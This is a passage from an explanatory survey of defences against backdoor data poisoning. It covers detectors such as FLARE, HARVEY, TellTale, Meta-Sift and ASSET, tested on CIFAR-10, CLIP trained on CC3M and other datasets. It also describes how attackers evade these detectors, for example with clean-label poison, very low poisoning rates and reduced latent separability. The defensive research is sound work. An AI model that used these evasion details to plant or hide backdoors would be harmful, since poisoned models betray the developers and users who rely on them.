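The network separates the classes most strongly in its last layers. If the detector uses these layers, clean images form many small clusters, one or more per class, and the detector can wrongly flag one of these as poison. Without these layers, the clean images of all classes tend to stay together in one loose cluster.

A cluster's stability is the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it first appears. Hou and colleagues expect poisoned images to form the more stable cluster because they share a trigger, whereas clean images vary more. So FLARE also assumes that poisoned images can be separated from clean ones, but it does not require them to be separable in the last hidden layer or within one class.

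Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, and retested activation clustering on the same data. Some attacks target a single class. In others, the trigger makes the model predict the class after the correct one, or the poisoned images carry random wrong labels. The table shows six of the 22 attacks.

| Attack | Activation clustering: TPR | FPR | FLARE: TPR | FPR |
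|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small patch, one target class | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Blended image, one target class | 0.0% | 6.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label, one target class | 0.0% | 7.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Small patch, each class to the next | 0.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Small patch, random wrong labels | 0.7% | 9.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Slight warping, random wrong labels | 0.3% | 9.9% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

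In five of these six attacks, activation clustering removed clean images and left almost all the poison. The fourth row is surprising because Chen and colleagues had used activation clustering to find nearly all the poison in an attack of the same form on handwritten digits. Digits are much simpler than CIFAR-10 photos, which may explain some of the difference. Hou and colleagues also found that this attack's poisoned images separate from clean ones in the early and middle layers but not in the deeper layers, which are the ones used for activation clustering.

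FLARE's lowest true positive rate among the 22 attacks was 80.5%, shown in the last row. FLARE always labels one cluster as poison, but on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it flagged only 0.01% of the images, compared with 7.3% for activation clustering. On unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, FLARE flagged 2.9%.

These results depend on a stability threshold in step 6, which Hou and colleagues set to 0.02. At 0.04, the false positive rate on the clean-label attack rose from 0% to 34%, and at 0.05 it reached 41% on the patch attack that moves each class to the next. A defender could not check the setting this way and would have to trust that 0.02 also suits a different dataset. A poisoning rate of 10% also means 5,000 poisoned images, plenty to form a dense cluster.

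### Poison as a local outlier

Web datasets of captioned images have no classes to examine one by one. Huang and colleagues studied CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations and mismatched pairs get different ones. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to plant a working backdoor in such a model.

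At that rate, the poisoned images are easier to find as outliers in random batches than as a cluster in the full dataset. There, they lie close together, because they share a trigger, and far from the clean images. But if a random batch of 1,024 images contains one poisoned image, there is a 90% chance that the rest are clean. The poisoned image then has no close neighbours, while most clean images have some.

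The detector first trains CLIP on the suspect data and computes the representations. It then draws random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs. For each image q it measures d(q), the distance to the 16th nearest representation in the batch, counting both images and captions. A large d(q) is already suspicious, but some kinds of clean image are also rare. A local outlier score corrects for this by comparing the image with its surroundings:

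score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

If d(q) is 6 and d is 2 for each of q's neighbours, the score is 3. An image in an evenly sparse region scores about 1, no matter how far away its neighbours are. Huang and colleagues also tried a variant called dimensionality-aware outlier detection, which adjusts each ratio for the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

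Huang and colleagues tested the detectors on CC3M, a web dataset of about three million captioned images, of which 2.3 million were still available. With a standard convolutional network as the image encoder, the variant had an AUROC of at least 97% against all ten attacks. The plain distance d(q) did nearly as well. With a vision transformer, AUROC ranged from 71% to 98%. The 71% came from a clean-label attack that succeeded only 19% of the time. Since the defender chooses the network, they suggest using the convolutional one for detection and then training any other model on the cleaned data.

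Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained. The attack success rate fell from between 67% and 100% to below 1% for seven of the nine attacks they tested this way. The other two still worked 9.6% and 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 2.3 million pairs include about 230 poisoned ones, so when 10% of the pairs are removed, about 999 of every 1,000 removed are clean. For the simplest trigger, removing 1% was enough. Huang and colleagues argue that losing the clean pairs does little harm because many of the highest-scoring pairs are useless anyway, such as those with placeholder images for pictures that are no longer available.

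Scanning CC3M took 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, or about one processor-hour. Training the CLIP model that supplies the representations took about 100 processor-hours, and training a new one on the cleaned data takes about another 100. The scan is therefore a small addition in computing time mainly for a developer who already planned to train such a model.

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, so a batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one on average, and each tends to look isolated.

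To test whether the pictures had created a backdoor, they used optimisation to search for a pattern that works as a trigger, both in their own trained model and in a public one trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. When they pasted the recovered patterns onto ordinary test images, their model matched the images to the birthday-cake caption 92.4% of the time and the public model did so 98.9% of the time. Optimisation can sometimes find such patterns in models without a backdoor too, so these rates are weaker evidence than they look. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the pictures.

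### When attackers reduce the separation

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that attackers can weaken the separation these detectors depend on. There was an earlier sign of this in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, even though the defender knew which class to search.

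One reply, from Chen and colleagues, is that the attacker in their setting does not choose the network or the training settings, so the poison would have to resemble clean data whichever network and settings the defender chose. They did not test this, and Tran and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who knows both the network's design and the training method.

Another reply, from Hayase and colleagues' work, is that a weak separation may still be detectable after rescaling. In the two-axis example, the plain method missed poison four standard deviations away from the clean data. But rescaling can only amplify an existing difference. If the shift were one standard deviation instead of four, the variance after rescaling would be 1.05 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and most of the poison would overlap with the clean examples.

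Hou and colleagues reply that poison which blends in at one layer may stand out at another. They report that FLARE also resists attacks adapted to it, but acknowledge earlier evidence that the separation between poisoned and clean data can shrink when the poisoning rate is low. Huang and colleagues' detector is designed for low rates and benefits from the poison being rare. They report that it still works at rates up to 10%, but at that rate a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 poisoned images, and the 16 nearest neighbours of each could all be poisoned. If they were, isolation would not explain how the detector finds poisoned images, unless it compared each image with many more neighbours.

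## Looking for poison in how examples are learned

The detectors in the previous section use representations from a network that has finished training. A defender can also monitor the training itself by recording every example's loss after each epoch (one pass through the training set). This approach assumes that the loss falls sooner for poisoned examples than for clean ones, or at least follows a different path over the epochs.

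### Why networks learn triggers early

A network needs many features to recognise speed-limit signs, because clean photos of them differ in angle, light, distance and the number on the sign. To fit poisoned photos, which show stop signs with a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", it only needs to learn that a yellow square means "speed limit". Every poisoned photo pushes the weights towards that rule, so the loss on all of them can fall together within a few epochs.

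*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. That loss fell fastest in the attacks that succeeded most often, and it fell faster at higher poisoning rates. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would work less often or require more poison. Khaddaj and colleagues defend their strongest-feature assumption with a similar argument.

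Iterative trimmed loss minimization relies on the opposite assumption, that low-loss examples are clean. Li and colleagues point out that its evidence on backdoors came from one simple kind of attack. This doesn't settle the conflict, because in their own experiments the network learned that attack's poisoned examples early too.

### Isolating a few examples and unlearning them

Flagging the examples with the lowest loss works poorly, because the loss of poisoned examples falls quickly only on average. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean ones have a low loss too. When Li and colleagues took the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, only 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

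Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore stops the clean examples from catching up. During the first 20 epochs the training program minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is an example's loss and γ is a chosen level, usually 0.5. The loss here is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the level, but the loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that they escape. With this trap in place, all 500 of the lowest-loss images were poisoned. The result was the same at γ = 1.0 and 1.5, and on two other datasets.

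As a detector, this has a false positive rate of zero but a true positive rate of only 10%, because the dataset contained 5,000 poisoned images. Removing the 500 and retraining achieved nothing, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Li and colleagues instead use the isolated images to make the network unlearn the backdoor. They first train for 60 more epochs on all the data to recover accuracy. In the last 20 epochs they minimise:

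average loss on the other examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.0%. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with a worst case of 29.8%. Isolating the images added less than 10% to the training time.

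Anti-Backdoor Learning is therefore mainly a form of robust training. A developer who wants to clean the dataset and pass it on still needs to find the other 4,500 poisoned images.

### HARVEY and the poisoned reference model

A model trained on verified clean data disagrees with the labels of many poisoned examples. Zhao and Wressnegger's detector HARVEY, described in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), reverses this comparison. It trains a poisoned reference model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and little else, so that the model agrees with the labels of poisoned examples and disagrees with those of most clean ones. The defender can build this model from the suspect data alone. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this is easier than extracting a clean reference from the same data, because the backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task.

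HARVEY measures agreement with a loss called reverse cross-entropy. Let p(k) be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let q(k) be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy is

−Σ q(k) ln p(k)

and the reverse version swaps the two:

−Σ p(k) ln q(k)

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so HARVEY replaces each 0 in q with a tiny number ε. Write C for −ln ε and p for the probability of the labelled class. The labelled class then contributes −p ln 1, which is 0. Every other class contributes C times its probability. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so the whole sum is:

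reverse cross-entropy = C(1 − p)

The loss runs from 0 to C, and HARVEY puts its threshold at the midpoint, C/2. Whatever the value of C, it therefore classifies an image as poisoned if the image's label gets a probability above one half. If C = 10, for example, the threshold is 5. An image whose label gets a probability of 0.98 has a loss of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so HARVEY classifies it as poisoned. An image whose label gets a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 10 × 0.6 = 6, so HARVEY classifies it as clean.

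Ordinary cross-entropy would rank the images the same way, since it also falls as p rises, but it has no upper limit and so no natural midpoint. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the reverse loss with ordinary cross-entropy and a threshold of 5, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points because HARVEY discarded too many clean images. With that threshold, HARVEY discards any image whose label gets a probability above 0.7%, so the comparison mostly shows that 5 was a bad threshold.

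The full procedure has four stages:

1. **Initial split.** Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the examples with the lowest loss as suspect and the other half as presumed clean. Discard the network.
2. **Learning and unlearning.** Train a new network on the suspect half for ten epochs, using the loss trap from Anti-Backdoor Learning at a much lower level. Then, for one epoch, raise the loss on the presumed clean examples that the network still classifies as labelled. Split the whole dataset again at C/2. Take the lower-loss half of the new suspect part, add a few examples of any class that is nearly absent, and train on this set in the next round. Do 20 rounds.
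3. **Second split.** Take the examples that are still suspect and split them at C/2 with the network saved after the first round. Return those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. **Final training.** Train an ordinary network on the clean set.

Repeating the split in stage 2 concentrates the poison. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and all 5,000 poisoned images land in the first suspect half, the poisoning rate in that half is 20%. A network trained on it learns the backdoor more strongly and so makes a better split in the next round. In the experiment Zhao and Wressnegger plot, the split settled after about ten rounds.

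Stage 3 corrects for clean images that were wrongly marked as suspects. After 20 rounds, the network is so biased towards the attacker's label that it also gives a high probability to clean images that rightly carry that label. If the label is "aeroplane", most clean aeroplanes end up among the suspects. The network from the first round still classifies ordinary images well enough to separate many of these clean images from the poison.

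Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on six attacks. Five of them poisoned 10% of the data, and the sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned half or all of the images in one class. They compared it with four defences that also need no clean data:

- Anti-Backdoor Learning, with the trap level that worked best for each attack;
- DBD, which first trains without labels and then treats the half of the data with the higher loss as poisoned;
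- D-ST, which looks for images that are unusually sensitive to changes such as rotation or cropping;
- CBD, which trains one network to absorb the backdoor and a second one to differ from it.

The table shows the highest attack success rate that each defence left among the six attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, larger network | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 10.3% | 55.8% | 100.0% |
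| DBD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| D-ST | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| CBD | 85.1% | 69.1% | 17.5% |
| HARVEY | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

HARVEY kept the worst case below 2% in these experiments and in others on German traffic signs. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried three more network designs on CIFAR-10, one attack reached 2.15%. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy was 93.6% with HARVEY and 93.7% without any defence.

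The attack success rates were low because HARVEY detected nearly all the poisoned images, with a true positive rate between 98.5% and 100% on CIFAR-10. It also discarded some clean images. These made up between 17% and 50% of the images it removed, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Losing them did little harm to accuracy, probably because a network that has learned the backdoor is most likely to match the labels of easy clean images, which contribute little to training the final network.

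HARVEY needs no verified examples and a moderate amount of computation. The whole procedure, including the final training, took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training and more than 19 hours for DBD.

### TellTale and the shape of the loss

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng et al., 2025) reports attacks in which poisoned examples do not have a lower loss than clean ones. In a source-specific backdoor, where the trigger works only on images of one class, such as aeroplanes, the loss was often higher on poisoned examples, probably because the network had to learn the trigger and the image's class together. In a clean-label attack that poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned examples was higher throughout training.

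Their detector, TellTale, therefore makes no assumption about whether the poison has a high or a low loss. It assumes only that an example's loss trajectory, the list of its losses after each epoch, has a different shape if the example is poisoned. It works as follows:

1. Train a network normally and record each example's loss after every epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the network's loss on validation data levels off. In CIFAR-10 runs of 120 epochs, this left roughly the last 25 to 35.
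3. Compress each remaining trajectory with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can reconstruct its input.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the compressed trajectory.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as outliers. Flag the examples that fall outside the main group.

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (its timing). An example with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 over four epochs has the same average loss as one with a loss of 0.2 at every epoch. They differ in the amplitude of the wave that reverses at every epoch, which is calculated by alternately adding and subtracting the losses and ignoring the sign of the result. The first example gives 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, an amplitude of 0.4, and the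 second gives 0. A third example with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 also has an amplitude of 0.4, but the opposite phase. Comparing losses epoch by epoch would make the first and third examples look very different, although their losses fluctuate equally strongly.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, TellTale found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 40.1% of the clean ones. Leaving out only the compression hurt performance nearly as much.

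DBSCAN matters because, unlike k-means, it can return a single group. When Gao and colleagues used k-means instead, it flagged 51% of an unpoisoned dataset. But DBSCAN needs a radius within which points count as neighbours, and one that suits one dataset may not suit another.

TellTale is not limited to images or classification, since every training method minimises some loss. Gao and colleagues also tried it on a regression task, estimating a person's age from a photo of their face. Clustering the members of each class would not work there, because the output is a number.

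| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, four dirty-label attacks | 1% or 5% | 97.2–99.9% | 0.14–0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, source-specific | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
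| Questions of six types | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |
| Age from faces (regression) | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The paper's abstract reports a true positive rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. The results for spoken digits and ImageNet fall slightly outside those limits but are still strong for a detector with no trusted reference. Gao and colleagues compared TellTale with ASSET and CT, two detectors that use a set of clean examples. On the clean-label attack, CT found only 12% of the poison, and on a source-specific attack, ASSET wrongly flagged 37.5% of the clean images. TellTale did better than either detector on both attacks.

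TellTale missed a total of 81 poisoned images in two of the dirty-label attacks. The trained network did not assign 49 of them to the attacker's class, so they apparently contributed little to the backdoor. The other 32 had the effect the attacker wanted.

### Rare poison

When few examples are poisoned, training pushes the network less strongly to learn the trigger early. Anti-Backdoor Learning has a further problem because it always isolates a fixed share of the data. If only 50 of 50,000 images were poisoned, at least 450 of the 500 it isolated would be clean, and the network would then unlearn those too. The lowest poisoning rate at which Li and colleagues report results for the full method is 1%. At that rate, the method reduced the success rates of six attacks from between 54% and 99.9% to between 0% and 13.4%.

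Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also stops the attack and preserves accuracy at poisoning rates below 10%. The lowest rate in their main experiments was 0.5%, in a clean-label attack that poisoned 500 of 100,000 Tiny-ImageNet images. HARVEY found 99% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell to zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those 500 images were the attacker's entire target class. Removing 495 of them left only five examples, so the final network would rarely predict that class with or without a trigger.

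TellTale has the best evidence at low poisoning rates. When a dirty-label attack poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10, TellTale found 98.3% of the poison with a false positive rate of 0.22%. When a clean-label attack poisoned only 0.05%, or 25 images, TellTale found 24 of them. But its false positive rate was 0.61%, so it also flagged about 305 clean images, which were about 93% of all the images it flagged.

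TellTale flagged 620 images (1.24%) in CIFAR-10 without any poison, more than it flagged in the dataset with 25 poisoned images. A defender therefore can't tell from the number of flagged images whether an attack took place.

### Clean-label poison and easy clean examples

A network can fit a correctly labeled poisoned photo by learning either the trigger or the picture's ordinary content, so it may learn the trigger more slowly. The evidence on whether networks learn this kind of poison early is mixed. Anti-Backdoor Learning cut the success rates of two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% or less, although the network had learned one attack's poison more slowly than that of most other attacks. The clean-label attack that Gao and colleagues studied directly contradicts the assumption that poison is learned early. A later test of loss-based isolation on a clean-label attack, described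 in the section on thresholds, also gave weak results.

HARVEY's first stage depends on the same assumption. HARVEY found at least 99% of the clean-label poison in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, but they did not test an attack whose poison has a higher loss than clean data. The initial split would tend to put such poison in the presumed clean half, and Stage 2 could then make the network unlearn the backdoor it is supposed to learn.

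Clean examples can also be easy to learn. This is why 370 of the 500 images that Li and colleagues isolated without the loss trap were clean. The trap removed this error, but the published test covers only one attack, which uses a small, fixed pattern. The trap might still fail on clean examples that repeat naturally. Huang and colleagues found 798 birthday-cake pictures with identical captions in a web dataset, and a network could learn this pairing as a simple, consistent rule, as it does with a trigger.

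TellTale seems to make the opposite mistake. In two experiments, the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that TellTale flagged, so those images were hard or perhaps mislabelled. A developer might not mind losing mislabelled images, but rare and difficult ones can be valuable.

These errors reduce accuracy only slightly when the dataset contains no poison. Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, and HARVEY lowered it by at most 1.3 percentage points on the three datasets tested. Both figures are averages over all classes, so accuracy on a single class could have fallen further.

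### Informed attackers

Li and colleagues left attackers who know about the loss trap to future work. Zhao and Wressnegger measured success rates of at most 2.6% for attacks designed to mislead HARVEY, with accuracy between 88% and 92%. Gao and colleagues tested TellTale against an attack designed to defeat detectors that use representations, and TellTale found 95.3% of the poison at a false positive rate of 2.0%. That attack is older than TellTale and does not target loss trajectories, so an attacker who knew about TellTale might do better.

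## Extracting a clean subset from untrusted data

A defender whose detector needs a trusted reference can try to make one by selecting examples from the suspect dataset that are very likely to be clean. The selection must contain almost no poison, though. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found this in *META-SIFT* when they put poisoned examples into the reference sets of five defences.

### How much poison a reference can tolerate

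Zeng and colleagues ran five defences, each with a clean reference and again with a contaminated one. The frequency detector looks for poisoned images, and MNTD classifies whole networks as poisoned or clean. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove a backdoor from a trained network. MW-Net is a robust training method for data with wrong labels.

| Defence | Size of reference | Poisoned examples in it | Measure | Result with clean reference | Result with contaminated reference |
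|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | ASR | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Frequency detector | 100 | 1 (1%) | TPR | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | AUROC | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | ASR | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 100 | 20 (20%) | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, less than 1% poison is enough to do damage, but the experiments show this only for I-BAU. MW-Net tolerated far more. Even with a fifth of its reference data mislabelled, it did much better than ordinary training, which reached 70.0% accuracy.

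The damage also seems to depend on which poisoned examples get into the reference set. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew the frequency detector's 100 reference images at random from data with 5% poison, so about five of them would have been poisoned. The detector still found 44.9% of the poison, far more than it had found with a single poisoned image in its reference set.

### What human inspectors miss

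The obvious way to get a clean reference is to have people check the data. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each, a different attack had poisoned 100 of the images. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset, so that nobody saw more than one. The inspectors viewed each image with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

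Inspectors missed 8.3% of the poison when the attacker had only changed labels, and an average of 10.8% across ten dirty-label backdoor attacks. The figure of over 86% that Han and colleagues cite is the average miss rate for five clean-label attacks. Inspectors also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison, so the inspectors did little better than chance on clean-label attacks.

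If a defender kept every image that an inspector did not flag, then at these average rates about 1.3% of the remaining images would be poisoned after a dirty-label backdoor attack and about 9.5% after a clean-label one. Both figures exceed the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. Inspectors might notice more in images larger than those in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

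### Why a small clean subset is an easier goal

Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned. To find all 500, a detector must classify every image correctly, including the poisoned ones that most resemble clean data. A defender who needs only 1,000 clean images as a reference can leave out every doubtful one. Leaving out 48,500 clean images does no harm, because they stay in the dataset for a detector to examine later.

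The selection still has to be much better than random. A random choice of 1,000 images would contain ten poisoned ones on average, and the chance that it contained none is about 1 in 24,000.

A defender who builds the reference set from the examples a detector finds least suspicious can end up with more poison than random selection would give. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing scores against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, taking 100 images from each class, and every score did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Selecting the images with the lowest spectral scores gave a fifth as much poison as random selection in one attack but 1.7 times as much in another. Selecting those with the highest loss early in training gave 4.5 times as much as random selection when the attacker had assigned random wrong labels, presumably because mislabelled images also have a high loss.

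Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY avoids this problem by learning a poisoned reference instead of a clean one.

### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a network trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. It therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Each example zᵢ gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part and 0 fully in the test part. The aim is to choose the weights that maximise

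Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ\*, zᵢ)

where θ\* stands for the network weights that minimise

Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

The first sum is the loss on the test part, and the second is the loss on the training part. This is a two-level optimisation because every change in the example weights changes the network being evaluated on the test part.

Suppose a network trained on clean photos has a loss of 0.2 on each other clean photo and 5 on each poisoned one. Moving a photo to the test part then adds 0.2 to the first sum if the photo is clean and 5 if it is poisoned. If the test part can hold only a limited number of photos, the sum is largest when as many of them as possible are poisoned.

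Training a new network for every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift adjusts the network and the weights together:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch, with every example weight at 1.
2. Take a batch of examples. A small weighting network converts each example's loss into a weight. Make a trial update of the classifier on the weighted batch.
3. Test the trial classifier on the same batch, counting each example in proportion to 1 − vᵢ, so that examples with low weights matter most.
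4. Adjust the weighting network to make this test loss larger.
5. Undo the trial update and update the classifier with the new weights. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every example has had one turn.
6. Do all of this five times with different random seeds, which gives five pairs of networks.
7. For each pair, make a copy of the dataset with random crops, rotations, flips and blurring, and compute the weight of every altered image. Average each image's five weights and select the images with the highest averages in each class.

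The last step favours images whose weight stays high under small random changes, because Zeng and colleagues expect this more of clean images than of poisoned ones. In a test with 5% poison, the largest selection without any poisoned image had 5,170 images. That number fell to 280 without the random changes, and to 1,550 with one pair of networks instead of five.

The two sums do not show which part is clean, since a network trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data. Meta-Sift assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned, so the larger part should be clean. To keep the training part large, it starts every weight at 1 and stops after one pass, which is a practical rule with no guarantee.

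Of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, two only changed labels, three were clean-label attacks and seven were dirty-label backdoors. Each poisoned either 10% to 33% of one class or 20% of the whole dataset. Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in three runs per attack, and none was poisoned. Zeng and colleagues report the same result for traffic signs, photos of faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with nine to eleven attacks on each.

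Meta-Sift was also tested on CIFAR-10 at lower and higher poisoning rates. With 1% of one class poisoned, a random choice of 100 images from that class would be clean about 37% of the time, so a single clean selection would prove little. But Meta-Sift succeeded in every run against three attacks at that rate. It also succeeded with 40% poison. At 50%, where its assumption that poison is a minority fails, the selections contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as random ones. Attacks designed to get poison into the selection failed as long as the poison remained a minority.

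Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while fully training an ordinary network on the same data took 5,411 seconds. Two of the five scores Zeng and colleagues compared it with were faster, at 10 and 210 seconds, but their selections were not clean. Memory is a bigger problem, because Meta-Sift needs several altered copies of the dataset.

The defences worked about as well with references selected by Meta-Sift as with truly clean ones. In five attacks on traffic signs, I-BAU left attack success rates of 4.5% to 10.7% with Meta-Sift's selections, compared with 5.3% to 18.8% with a clean reference and over 93% with a random selection. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Meta-Sift's selections do slightly better than random clean images because they are unusually consistent.

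The selection is too small to replace the dataset. On traffic signs, it could grow to about 10% of the data before its purity dropped when the attacker had changed only labels, but only to about 5% in a clean-label attack. A developer still needs a detector to clean the rest.

### Incompatible groups

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* also relies on the idea that clean and poisoned data do not help a network learn each other, but it divides the entire dataset. To define incompatibility, take a group of examples S and train a network on a random part of it, typically a quarter or a half. Let e(S) be the network's average error on all of S. Then add a second group T, draw the random part from both groups together, and call the new average error on S e(S | T). T is incompatible with S if

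e(S | T) ≥ e(S)

In the road-sign dataset, S could be the ordinary photos and T the stop signs labelled "speed limit". T is incompatible with S if replacing some ordinary photos in the training sample with these stop signs never makes the network better at classifying ordinary photos.

The paper proves a theorem for datasets made of two groups in which every subset of one group is incompatible with every subset of the other. Among all subsets with the lowest error e, the smallest lies entirely in one group, because removing incompatible examples from a mixed subset never increases its error. If one group is clean and the other poisoned, a defender could remove that subset and repeat the search on the remaining data, dividing the dataset into subsets that are each entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

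An exact search would again take too long. The practical algorithm trains a network on a random part of the data, computes the loss on every example and keeps those with the lowest loss. It then trains on a random part of the kept examples and repeats the process, keeping fewer each time. The examples left at the end form one group. The algorithm removes them and starts again on the rest.

To find out which groups are clean, the defender trains a network on each group and lets it vote on all of them. A network votes for a group if it classifies more than half of the group's examples correctly, and its vote counts in proportion to the number of examples it was trained on. A group counts as clean if the votes for it represent more than half of the dataset. The paper proves that this works under four conditions:

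- every group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned;
- more than half of all the examples are clean;
- a network trained on one clean group classifies more than half of every other clean group correctly;
- a network trained on a clean group gets at least half of every poisoned group wrong.

Suppose there are clean groups of 400, 300 and 200 examples and a poisoned group of 100. Each clean group receives at least 900 of the 1,000 votes, while the poisoned group receives only its own 100. If the poisoned group instead consists of correctly labelled dog photos with a small trigger, networks trained on clean dog photos will probably classify most of them correctly, and the group could then receive all 1,000 votes. The third condition can also fail if the only photos of snow-covered signs form one small group, because networks trained on other signs may misclassify those photos and vote to reject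 clean data.

In the paper's own experiments on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the method cut the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 cases. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on traffic signs. The doubtful fourth condition may explain why the method did worse in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests with trigger-only clean-label attacks.

### Pushing the loss in opposite directions

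*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) detects poisoned examples using a small reference set. Unlike SAGE, it needs no labels for that set and no verified poison. It trains a network by alternately lowering a loss on the reference set and raising it on the suspect data. Clean examples in the suspect data resemble the reference set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing offsets the increase for poisoned examples, so their loss ends up high.

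The loss in the first step is the variance of the network's raw class scores, the numbers that it later converts into probabilities:

loss = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here k is the number of classes, fᵢ is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. Lowering this loss on the reference evens out the network's class scores for clean images. If the suspect data have labels, the second step raises cross-entropy instead, because this works faster.

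This simple version fails when poison is rare, because clean examples dominate every batch of suspect data. It also fails when the network learns the poison slowly, because over a long training run it can memorise which images are in the reference set. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that selects the most suspicious examples in each batch. A small network takes the class scores from another network trained on the suspect data, and learns to output 0 for reference examples and 1 for the suspect batch. Clean examples in the batch resemble the reference examples, so the small network gives its highest outputs mainly to poisoned ones. ASSET then raises the loss only on the selected examples.

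Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET averaged a true positive rate of 95.8% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. The hardest attack was a clean-label one with 25 poisoned images. ASSET found 23 of them, while none of seven other detectors found more than three. In two attacks that poisoned half the dataset, ASSET missed at most eight of the 25,000 poisoned images. A defender with a reliable reference does not need to assume that rare examples are suspicious.

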